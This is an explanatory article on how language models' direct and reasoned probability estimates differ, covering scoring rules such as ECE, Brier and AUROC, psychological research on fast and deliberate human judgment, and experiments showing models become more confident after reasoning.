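# Direct and reasoned probability estimates from language models

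## Two ways to ask a language model for a probability

A language model is a program that continues text. Because it can continue a question with an answer, people also use it to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a bill will pass or that the answer the model has just given is right. A *direct estimate* is a probability that the model gives without first writing any reasoning, and a *reasoned estimate* is one that it gives after writing out reasoning. The two can differ, and it isn't obvious which deserves more trust. Written reasoning may bring in considerations that a quick answer misses, but it may also push the number closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence warrants.

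*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a pool of questions to test how well language models forecast. One question, from the forecasting website Metaculus, is whether the Cavendish, the banana most Western shoppers know, will account for less than half of worldwide banana exports in any year before 2035. A fungus destroyed the export trade in the Cavendish's predecessor, the Gros Michel, and a related fungus is now spreading through Cavendish plantations, where the plants are all clones and have no resistance.

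For a direct estimate, Karger and colleagues give the model the question and its background and tell it to always answer with a number between 0 and 1. If it can't answer, it should use the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. For a reasoned estimate, they give it a seven-step "scratchpad". The model rephrases the question, lists reasons for "no" and rates their strength, does the same for "yes", weighs all the reasons, writes an initial probability, checks whether that number is too confident or not confident enough, and then gives its forecast. Danny Halawi and colleagues developed both prompts for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). For the banana question, the direct prompt might produce only "0.15", while the scratchpad prompt might produce several paragraphs on fungi and replanting, followed by 0.05.

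### How a model comes to write an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a pass. If the model must answer immediately, it has only the passes over the question. Writing before it answers gives it many more passes and lets it use the intermediate results it has written.

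That written reasoning is called the *chain of thought*. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that it substantially improved performance on arithmetic and commonsense questions when the prompt contained worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues got comparable gains by adding "let's think step by step", according to *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026). Developers have since trained models to reason this way by default. A *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, has usually gone through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems with checkable answers and the training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. The resulting chains are long, and *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "slow thinking", in which the model explores alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks.

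### Kinds of direct and reasoned estimate

Someone who can see the network's output doesn't need the model to write anything. They can put the banana question, end the prompt with "Answer:", and read off the *token probability*, the probability that the network assigns to "Yes" as the next token. Some of the probability will sit on irrelevant tokens such as "The", so they divide by the total on the allowed answers:

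$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model puts 0.12 on "Yes", 0.48 on "No" and 0.40 on everything else, the estimated probability of "Yes" is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48), or 0.20. Reasoning can't affect this estimate, because the model writes no text. But the number may not measure what we want. In the developer's tutorial *Build your own decision model*, Tahir (2026) reads the probabilities of options A to E from a small open model and warns that, without additional training, they probably reflect confidence about the next token and not the true chance that the answer is correct. For example, a model might assign "No" a higher probability partly because replies often begin with "No".

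Companies now sell *decision models*, which are built around this single pass and choose among fixed options without writing any reasoning. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, name five products, including TypeSafe's Jev and OpenAI's service for checking conditions and selecting from fixed options, described in its *Decisions* guide. Google followed in November 2026. Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, advertise "calibrated" decisions on 1,000 questions in one pass. Husain and Saha are more guarded about such products and discuss how users can calibrate the scores to make them more useful as confidence estimates.

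Many deployed models don't expose their token probabilities, but a user can still ask for a number. The model then generates a *stated probability* as ordinary text, which research papers call "verbalized confidence". Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten phrases with ranges attached, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)", while other researchers ask for a bare decimal. A stated probability may not match the same model's token probability on the same question. For example, a model that puts 0.20 on "Yes" may well write "0.05".

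Reasoning models write a chain of thought by default, so researchers who want a direct estimate can start the reply themselves. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give a forecasting model an empty, closed reasoning block followed by the marker that begins the answer. What the model writes next is a *forced answer*. Researchers can also cut the reasoning short, as Yoon and colleagues do at successive points, collecting the answer and the confidence each time. Forcing an answer puts the model in a situation unlike the one it normally works in, so the answer may be worse than one from a model trained to reply briefly.

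For reasoned estimates, the source of the reasoning matters. An ordinary chat model reasons because someone prompts it to, as with the scratchpad, while a reasoning model is trained to reason and does so at greater length, revising its earlier steps more often. There is no strong reason to expect both kinds of reasoning to change a probability in the same way, so a 2024 result about scratchpads may not apply to the reasoning models of 2026.

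### The chance of an event and the chance of being right

The banana question calls for an *event probability*, the chance that something in the world happens. Most experiments instead measure *answer confidence*. Researchers give the model a question with a known answer, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*, and then ask how likely its answer is to be correct. The difference matters because forecasters want event probabilities, while much of the evidence concerns answer confidence.

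For a yes-or-no question, one can convert between event probability and answer confidence. An event probability of 0.10 for the banana collapse is equivalent to answering "no" with 90% confidence; in general, the answer confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. This conversion doesn't work for open-ended questions, because the model first has to come up with a candidate answer. Questions about the future can also be open-ended. Sarfati and colleagues use forecasting questions whose answers are names or short phrases, so their model's stated probability is the chance that the answer it has picked will turn out right.

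Reasoning can also resolve more uncertainty about a mathematics problem than about a forecast. Working through a sum can justify moving from a vague guess to near certainty, but no amount of reasoning can do that for the banana trade in 2034, because the facts that will settle the question don't exist yet. Good calibration after reasoning on mathematics problems is therefore rather weak evidence of good calibration on forecasts.

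Answer confidence even changes its meaning with the moment of asking. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a method that trains models to state confidence at both moments, write the difference as

$$P(c=1 \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the chain of thought, $\hat{y}$ the answer and $c=1$ means that the answer is correct. Before any reasoning, the number can only be the chance that the model will solve the question. Afterwards it is the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves some problem in six attempts out of ten, 0.6 is the right confidence beforehand. After an attempt that ran into a contradiction the right number is lower, and after one that passed a check it is higher. The two numbers differ, and neither is a mistake.

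### Scoring probabilities

Let $p_i$ be the probability given for case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not.

*Calibration* is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the events it gives a probability of 70% happen, and in general $\Pr(y=1 \mid p=q) = q$ for every value $q$ that it uses. *Discrimination* is how well higher probabilities separate what happens from what doesn't, whatever the exact numbers. A forecaster can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving 0.02 to everything that later happens and 0.01 to everything that doesn't.

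The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar probability, often ten of them, takes the gap between mean probability and observed frequency in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the group's predictions that came true, and $\bar{p}_b$ is their mean probability. A lower ECE is better. Finlay and colleagues point out a well-known flaw in ECE. A model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every question looks well calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify which answers are wrong.

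The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, again with lower values better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

On the validation questions of *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, five candidate prompts for a direct estimate scored between 0.246 and 0.279. Even the best of them barely beat a forecaster who always gives 0.5, who would score 0.25.

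The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster gives $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero only at $p=q$, so giving a number above or below $q$ makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper.

Calibration and discrimination both enter the Brier score, and one can pull them apart. When all the forecasts within a group are equal,

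$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the overall frequency. The opening term, *reliability*, is a squared version of the calibration gap. The term with the minus sign, *resolution*, measures how much the observed frequencies differ between groups, and it lowers the score. What remains depends only on the events. *CHAIN* (2026), a paper on a forecasting system, gives reliability and resolution separately alongside the Brier score, which is good practice and not yet common.

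For discrimination alone there is *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is worse than the thing. Draw one case that came true and one that didn't, at random; AUROC is the chance that the true one had the higher probability, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_i > p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_i = p_j), \qquad y_i = 1,\; y_j = 0$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Sarfati and colleagues note that AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so rescaling them without changing that order does not affect it.

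### Ten events

Suppose a model gives probabilities for ten events, six of which happen. Its direct estimate is 0.60 for each event. Its reasoned estimate is 0.90 for seven of the events, five of which happen, and 0.10 for the other three, one of which happens.

The direct estimate has an ECE of 0 because 60% of the events it gave a 60% probability happened. Its Brier score is $(6 \times 0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.24$.

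The reasoned estimate is too extreme in both groups. The frequency was 5/7, about 0.71, where it gave 0.90, and 1/3 where it gave 0.10. The ECE is $0.7 \times 0.186 + 0.3 \times 0.233$, or 0.20. For the Brier score, the seven events given 0.90 contribute $5 \times 0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.9^2 = 1.67$, and the three given 0.10 contribute $0.9^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.83$. The total is 2.50, which averages to 0.25 over the ten events.

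The direct estimate therefore scores better on both measures, but only the reasoned estimate gives some indication of which of the ten events will happen. Replacing 0.90 with 5/7 and 0.10 with 1/3 keeps that information and lowers the reasoned estimate's Brier score to about 0.21, below that of the direct estimate.

| | Direct | Reasoned | Reasoned, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.60 for all ten | 0.90 for seven, 0.10 for three | 0.71 for seven, 0.33 for three |
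| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the decomposition, the reasoned estimate's resolution of 0.03 lowered its score, but its reliability term of 0.04 raised the score by more. The correction improves the score by removing the reliability term while keeping the resolution. The direct estimate has zero for both, so a correction cannot improve it. In this sense, the worse calibrated estimate can carry more information.

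The correction is fitted to the outcomes of the same ten events it is scored on, and it would do less well on new events. This is a serious problem with so few events. If one more of the three unlikely events had happened, the corrected value would have been 2/3 instead of 1/3. If the long-run frequency in that group is really one half, a forecast of 1/3 will have an average penalty of 0.28 per future event, compared with 0.22 here. It is safer to treat the ten events as standing for ten thousand in the same proportions, because *recalibration*, which adjusts probabilities by a rule fitted to past outcomes, needs a reasonable number of those outcomes.

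### What spoils a comparison

The two estimates are hard to compare in practice because the "direct" prompt often doesn't forbid reasoning, reasoning often changes the answer as well as the confidence, and many experiments take the two estimates from different models.

Language models often reason before giving a "direct" answer when nothing forbids it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from doing so. The researchers then asked 29 models whose weights anyone can download for a final answer without working. On grade-school mathematics, 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens, and the share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. A judge model found a step toward the answer in 63% of these long replies, while short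 replies almost never contained one. When the researchers forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were still long.

To see how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues also forced the direct answer by writing its opening and stopping the model a few words later. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with requested direct answers, and by 16.0 points compared with forced ones. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but the same problem would affect probabilities, since a "direct" estimate that already contains reasoning will look more like the reasoned one than it should. Forcing is an imperfect remedy because it changes how some models answer. Evaluators of the newest systems also have little choice, because the flagship models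 of three leading developers can no longer be run with reasoning switched off.

This may be less of a problem for forecasting questions. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tried to stop six models from reasoning and found the least visible reasoning on yes-or-no questions, more on multiple choice and the most on open-ended questions. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended replies even with its thinking mode disabled. Most forecasting questions have a yes-or-no outcome, but the model has to reply with a number, and it is unclear whether it then behaves as it does when it answers "yes" or "no".

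A subtler problem arises when reasoning changes the model's answer. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia with 60% confidence, then reasons and names Canberra with 95%. This rise doesn't show whether reasoning inflates confidence, because the two numbers refer to different claims. Sarfati and colleagues found that their model's forced answer differed from its usual reasoned answer on about a third of their main test questions. Averages can mislead in the same way. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% while average stated confidence stays at 80%, calibration improves because the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 5.

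The effect of reasoning on confidence is easiest to see when the answer doesn't change. Yoon and colleagues track a model's confidence through a single chain of thought in which the answer is the Athenian reformer Cleisthenes throughout. Confidence rises when the text mentions that he also created the council of 500, drops when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and rises again once Pericles is ruled out. Estimating the probability of an event on a yes-or-no question has the same advantage, since the question fixes the claim.

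Comparisons between different models are the hardest to interpret. Yoon and colleagues compare six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same families, and most of these pairs are separate checkpoints (separately trained versions of a network). Any difference in calibration could therefore come from the reasoning or from whatever else the developers changed in training. The exception is Qwen3, a single model with a thinking mode that users can switch on and off. Yoon and colleagues switch it off much as Sarfati and colleagues do, with an empty reasoning block, but then prompt the model to reason step by step in its ordinary reply. They are therefore comparing a prompted chain of thought with a trained one, rather than a direct estimate with a reasoned one.

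## How people judge probabilities quickly and after deliberation

Psychologists were comparing quick and considered judgments decades before anyone could do so with a language model, and they faced the same difficulty, which is that a quick answer may already involve some reasoning. Most of them start from *dual-process theory*, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Experiments don't always support the popular version of the theory, in which fast thinking makes mistakes and slow thinking corrects them. On some classic problems, most people who were right after deliberating had already been right in their first answer. In at least one study, people made worse predictions after going through their reasons.

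### Type 1 and Type 2 processes

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, discuss a 1969 survey of 84 people at two psychology meetings. The respondents, some of whom had written statistics textbooks, trusted small samples too much, even though most could have worked out the right answers on paper. They seemed to have two ways of answering a statistical question, one fast and effortless, the other slow and governed by rules. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the names "System 1" and "System 2" for these.

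In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) avoid those names, which Stanovich had introduced, because they wrongly suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. They use the terms *Type 1* and *Type 2 processes* instead. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Recognising a face is an example. A Type 2 process needs working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible, which requires keeping an imagined situation separate from beliefs about the real one. Working out what would follow from each of two job offers is an example.

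Other contrasts, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious, often accompany this distinction but don't define it, and neither does accuracy. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to assume that Type 1 processes cause all errors and that Type 2 processes always lead to the right answer. Rules practised until they are automatic also run as Type 1 processes, so an expert's instant judgment can be very good. How good it is depends on the environment. A "benign" environment offers useful cues that the person has learned through long practice. A "hostile" one lacks such cues, or has cues that somebody else has arranged for their own benefit. In *Instinct vs Reason*, Thompson (2010) gives the example of advertisers who rely on familiarity to make a product appealing.

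Deliberate (Type 2) thinking also varies in quality. According to Evans and Stanovich, people can do it slowly and carefully or quickly and casually, depending partly on how inclined they are to look for other points of view.

In Evans and Stanovich's *default-interventionist* view, a Type 1 process supplies a default answer, and Type 2 reasoning then either leaves it alone or replaces it. Other theorists, such as Steven Sloman, think that both types run in parallel and compete. If the default-interventionist view is right, people who correctly answer a problem with a tempting wrong answer should typically have thought of the wrong answer first.

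### Base rates and conjunctions

In the standard test problems, a tempting answer conflicts with the correct one. One problem used in *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) describes a study with 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers. A person drawn at random from the study is strong, and participants judge whether that person is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer.

Many people choose the boxer. To see why that is a mistake, suppose that 90% of boxers and 20% of engineers count as strong. These two percentages are invented for illustration, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. The group then contains 4.5 strong boxers, on average, and 199 strong engineers, so

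$$P(\text{boxer} \mid \text{strong}) = \frac{0.9 \times 5}{0.9 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 995} = \frac{4.5}{203.5} \approx 0.02$$

The description raises the chance that the person is a boxer from 0.5% to about 2%. For a boxer to be more likely than an engineer, strength would have to be more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers. Some descriptions are so informative that the group sizes no longer matter. Bago and De Neys give the example of a pregnant person in a sample of men and women, and they chose milder descriptions to avoid such cases. Psychologists call the tendency to give too little weight to group sizes *base-rate neglect*.

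The *conjunction fallacy* is a violation of an even simpler rule. Two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

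Professional forecasters made the same mistake about real events. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The forecasters seem to have judged how plausible the story was, and the added detail made it more plausible. Spelling out a scenario may therefore make a forecast worse, because a scenario is a conjunction of events.

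Evans and Stanovich report two experiments by Wim De Neys that suggest deliberation helps people solve the Linda problem. People who committed the fallacy answered faster than those who didn't, and correct answers dropped sharply when participants had to hold something else in working memory, which makes deliberation harder.

Evans and Stanovich use experiments on logical arguments to answer the objection that a memory task makes any problem harder, whatever kind of thinking it needs. In three experiments from 1983, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions, so belief influenced their judgment of logic. Under time pressure or a memory load, people relied less on logic and more on belief. If the task had just become too hard, they would have guessed more, and both influences should have weakened.

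Not everyone accepts that this takes two types of process. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and that a conflict between rules can explain the results. Evans and Stanovich reply that two different mechanisms could both follow rules, and they cite brain imaging and the link between intelligence and success on these problems. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, argues that the default-interventionist model they end up defending looks much like the single-process model they reject. This dispute is hard to settle, partly because the theories are loosely specified, but the claim about order is easier to test.

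### When the first answer was already right

Correct answers take longer on average, but this doesn't show that people thought of a wrong answer first. A person might start deliberating straight away and never consider the tempting answer. Testing this requires recording each person's first answer and their answer after deliberation.

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011), in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, compared quick and considered answers using the *two-response method*. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. They rarely changed their minds. The more confident they felt about the first answer, the less time they spent rethinking it and the less likely they were to change it. Confidence therefore partly determines whether people deliberate at all, so misplaced confidence can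 leave a wrong first answer uncorrected.

Some participants might still have deliberated before giving their "first" answer. Bago and De Neys tried to prevent this in four experiments with about 420 people in total. In one, they only asked for a fast answer. In another, they set a deadline of three seconds, because people in a pretest needed 2.6 to 2.9 seconds just to read the final part of the problem and click on something. In a third, participants had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving the first answer. The last experiment combined the memory task and the deadline.

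Participants answered base-rate problems like the one about the boxer and judged whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from their two premises. The table gives the results for problems on which the tempting answer was wrong, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
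| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When the final answer was right, the first answer had also been right in 74.8% of cases on the base-rate problems and 87.6% on the syllogisms. The default-interventionist view predicts that most of these people should have started with the wrong answer. The deadline and the dots also did not reduce the share of trials on which both answers were right, although they should have if those first answers had depended on deliberation.

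Deliberation corrected some mistakes, but not many. In the table, accuracy rose from about 33% to 40% on the base-rate problems and from 46% to 48% on the syllogisms. When people changed their answer to a base-rate problem, the new answer was right about three times in four. Perhaps the participants didn't try very hard, since they were anonymous online workers who earned 30 to 50 cents. In the last experiment, they were also still memorising dots when they gave their final answer. Better motivated people might gain more from deliberation.

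Bago and De Neys think that guessing can't explain the pattern of early right answers, although some could be lucky guesses because there were only two options. People who guess would do equally well on conflict problems and on problems where the tempting answer was also correct. Participants were right both times far more often on the second kind, in about 91% of base-rate trials and 73% of syllogism trials. Individuals were also fairly consistent from one problem to the next. The argument seems strong for base rates and a little less so for syllogisms, where first answers to the conflict problems were right close to half the time.

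The participants' quick task was also rather simple, because they could get every base-rate problem right by choosing the larger group, without combining the group sizes with the description. A fast correct choice shows that the person took in the base rate, but not that they would have given a probability anywhere near 2%.

Pennycook, Trippas and colleagues (2014), in *Base Rates*, found other signs that people register base rates quickly. They told participants to answer some problems from the statistics and others purely from their beliefs about the person. When the base rate and the stereotype conflicted, participants became slower and less confident, and the base rates disturbed the belief judgments as much as the stereotypes disturbed the statistical ones. If only slow thinking could handle base rates, they shouldn't have interfered with fast judgments based on a stereotype.

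Whether base rates or stereotypes interfere more may depend on who is judging. Thompson and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test with 224 people, half of them under a strict deadline. Among people with high cognitive ability, base rates interfered with judgments based on stereotypes more than stereotypes interfered with judgments based on base rates. The reverse was true among people with low ability. People with high ability may therefore owe some of their advantage on these problems to better first answers rather than more careful second ones.

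Most of these studies asked people to make a choice, but researchers at the University of Saskatchewan asked 62 volunteers for probabilities from 0 to 100, first immediately and then after free deliberation. Only half of the volunteers saw the base rates. Base rates shifted even the first estimates, and people didn't take longer to give them. But when the base rate and the description supported different answers, people hardly ever gave a number in between. Their first estimates fell into two clusters, averaging about 10% and 92%, as if people had picked one piece of information and ignored the other. After deliberation the clusters were slightly further apart, averaging 8% and 93%.

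The volunteers revised about half of these estimates. They moved toward the base rate in 30% of cases and away from it in 23%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The average shifted toward the stereotype because some of the moves in that direction were large. The volunteers seem to have used the extra thought to decide which information to believe. It didn't lead them to combine the base rate with the stereotype, which the calculation for the boxer requires.

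*The temporal dynamics of base rate neglect*, by Travers, Rolison and Feeney, however, questions whether people are intuitive statisticians. In an earlier experiment, in 2016, the same researchers tracked people's mouse cursors during the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. Cursors moved toward the tempting answer first, even when people went on to choose the right one, while people who chose a wrong answer showed no such movement toward the right one. The default-interventionist view predicts this pattern. Perhaps people are less likely to have a correct intuition about these puzzles, which need some algebra, than about a problem that anyone can solve by noticing that 995 is bigger than 5.

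Deliberation can also increase the weight people give to base rates, as researchers found in *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*. They accept that people have some intuitive access to base rates, but argue that stereotypes may be more salient and that people may neglect base rates partly because they don't deliberate enough. They also consider the possibility that people do deliberate and decide that the description of a person is better evidence than the base rate.

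### Deliberation and the accuracy of predictions

The evidence that deliberation helps is more mixed for predictions about sport and politics, where people can't work out the answer as they can with a laboratory puzzle.

Halberstadt and Levine (1999), in *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*, asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in the "Sweet 16" round of the American college tournament. Half analysed and listed their reasons before predicting, while the other half were told not to analyse their reasons. Those who listed reasons picked fewer winners, and their predicted margins of victory were further from the real ones. The round has only eight games, so a few upsets can affect everyone's score, and the result would be more convincing if it held over several seasons.

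Listing reasons may do harm because people write down what is easy to put into words and then give it too much weight. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. For students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Similarly, a basketball fan who lists reasons may replace a sound overall impression of a team, built up over many games, with two or three facts about injuries and rebounds.

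*Predicting Soccer Matches After Unconscious and Conscious Thought as a Function of Expertise* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments in which people predicted matches immediately, after two minutes of conscious thought, or after two minutes on a distracting task that was supposed to let them think about the matches unconsciously. Experts did best after the distraction. Among people who answered immediately or thought consciously, those who knew more about soccer predicted no better than those who knew less.

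The claim about unconscious thought hasn't held up well. In *Predicting Soccer Matches*, González-Vallejo and Phillips (2010) reassessed the evidence and judged it weak on theoretical and statistical grounds. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for the same advantage in a choice task with 399 participants and found none. But the comparison between immediate and conscious predictions doesn't depend on that claim. In these experiments, two minutes of deliberation didn't help experts use their knowledge, though a null result from small samples is weak evidence that deliberation is useless.

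The best evidence in favour of deliberation comes from *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a study of a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 geopolitical events over two years. Forecasters who spent longer deliberating were more accurate, as were those who updated their forecasts more often and those who scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

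These are correlations, because the tournament's organisers did not randomly assign some forecasters to think for longer. People who take more time over a forecast may also be more interested, better informed or more careful in other ways. The organisers did randomly assign training in probabilistic reasoning, and it improved accuracy. This shows that knowing how to deliberate helps, but it does not test whether deliberating for longer does.

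The tournament also differed from the basketball study in that its forecasters could look things up, which may explain the conflicting results. Forecasters answering a question about an election could spend time finding the latest polls, whereas fans listing reasons in a laboratory could use only what they already knew. Deliberation may well have different effects when it brings in new evidence than when it reworks old impressions, and neither study separates the two.

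### Reasons and confidence

Giving reasons can also change how sure people are without making them more accurate. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people explained why something might be true, or imagined that it was, and usually then considered it more likely. For example, before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others that Gerald Ford had. Each group then rated the candidate it had imagined winning as more likely to win. Imagining a result provides no evidence about it, so the groups' estimates differed even though neither had learned anything about the election.

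Koehler argues that people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true when they try to explain it. They frame the problem around it, interpret ambiguous facts in its favour and search for more facts that fit. The hypothesis then seems more probable than before, and they may not realise that trying to explain it caused the change.

A person's own first answer can play the same part as an assigned hypothesis. In the three-stage model of Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), intuition first produces one or more initial answers. If they conflict and the person notices, deliberation begins. It may then override the leading answer or rationalise it, which means finding a justification for what the person was already inclined to say. Evans and Stanovich describe a clear case of rationalisation from a logic task in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people choose the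 cards that the rule mentions, which is usually wrong. When asked why, they appeal to the logic of the task. According to Evans and Stanovich, no participant is known to have named this kind of bias as the reason for a wrong answer.

If people mostly look for reasons that support their answer, then making them look for reasons against it should improve their confidence judgments. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this in *Reasons for Confidence*, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, on which people are usually overconfident. In one experiment, participants wrote reasons for and against both answers before choosing one and stating the probability that it was correct. Their confidence came noticeably closer to their accuracy.

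To isolate what had helped, the other experiment had participants choose an answer and then write one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. Calibration improved only when people had to write a reason against their answer. Asking for a supporting reason probably added little because they had already thought of supporting reasons themselves.

These questions concern answer confidence, and the method may not work as well for event probabilities. But a related result suggests that the benefit isn't limited to quizzes. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies on whether it deters murder, one suggesting that it does and one that it doesn't. Participants tended to find the study on their own side more convincing and to become more extreme in their views. Telling them to be as objective and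 unbiased as possible didn't prevent this, but it did help to have them ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

### Three predictions about a second estimate

The research supports three different expectations about what happens to a person's immediate probability estimate once they think it over. Suppose someone immediately estimates a 70% chance that the strong participant is one of the five boxers.

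On the default-interventionist view, deliberation corrects the first estimate, so the estimate should fall a long way, toward 2%, as the person realises how few boxers there are. Over many questions, second estimates should have a better Brier score than first ones, and the improvement should be largest where the tempting answer is wrong and the person has what they need to correct it. The two-response experiments don't refute this view, but they suggest that such corrections are uncommon and that the first answer to many questions is already right.

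If deliberation serves to justify the first answer, the estimate should rise, perhaps to 85%, as the person reflects that boxers train every day while engineers sit at desks. Estimates would seldom cross 50%, but they would become more extreme. More extreme estimates would improve calibration for someone whose 70% judgments come true 85% of the time, but worsen it for the overconfident people in most of these experiments. Even then, the second estimate might be useful, because the average of a person's two estimates can be more accurate than either one.

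The remaining possibility is that deliberation helps only when people look for contrary evidence. If so, spending ten minutes on why the participant might be a boxer would leave the estimate at 70% or raise it, while spending one minute on why they might be an engineer would lower it. The experiments of Koriat and his colleagues fit this explanation best, although they measured confidence in quiz answers. The basketball result also fits if the fans mostly listed reasons for the team they already favoured.

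A person who finds a proof should become more confident, but so will a person who has merely talked themselves into a conclusion. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't show which of these happened.

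## Exam questions answered with and without reasoning

Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can check whether a model's increase in confidence was justified. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with two prompts, one asking for only the letter of the answer and one asking for reasoning first. All seven models were more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

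The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to moral disputes. With the direct prompt, the model had to respond with only a letter, in a fixed format. With the reasoning prompt, it had to think step by step, "considering at least three steps", and finish with the letter in the same format. Both prompts included the same sample question, about a car's average speed over a two-part trip, but only the reasoning prompt showed the working. Fu and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its answer by the token probability of the letter it chose.

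Five of the models were small, with downloadable weights (two versions of Llama, plus Mistral, Gemma 2 and Yi), and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Reasoning made all of them more accurate overall. Fu and colleagues found that it also raised confidence in both right and wrong answers, with many more probabilities close to 1. The rise was therefore not only a result of the models getting more answers right, which would increase average confidence by itself because models are more confident when they are right.

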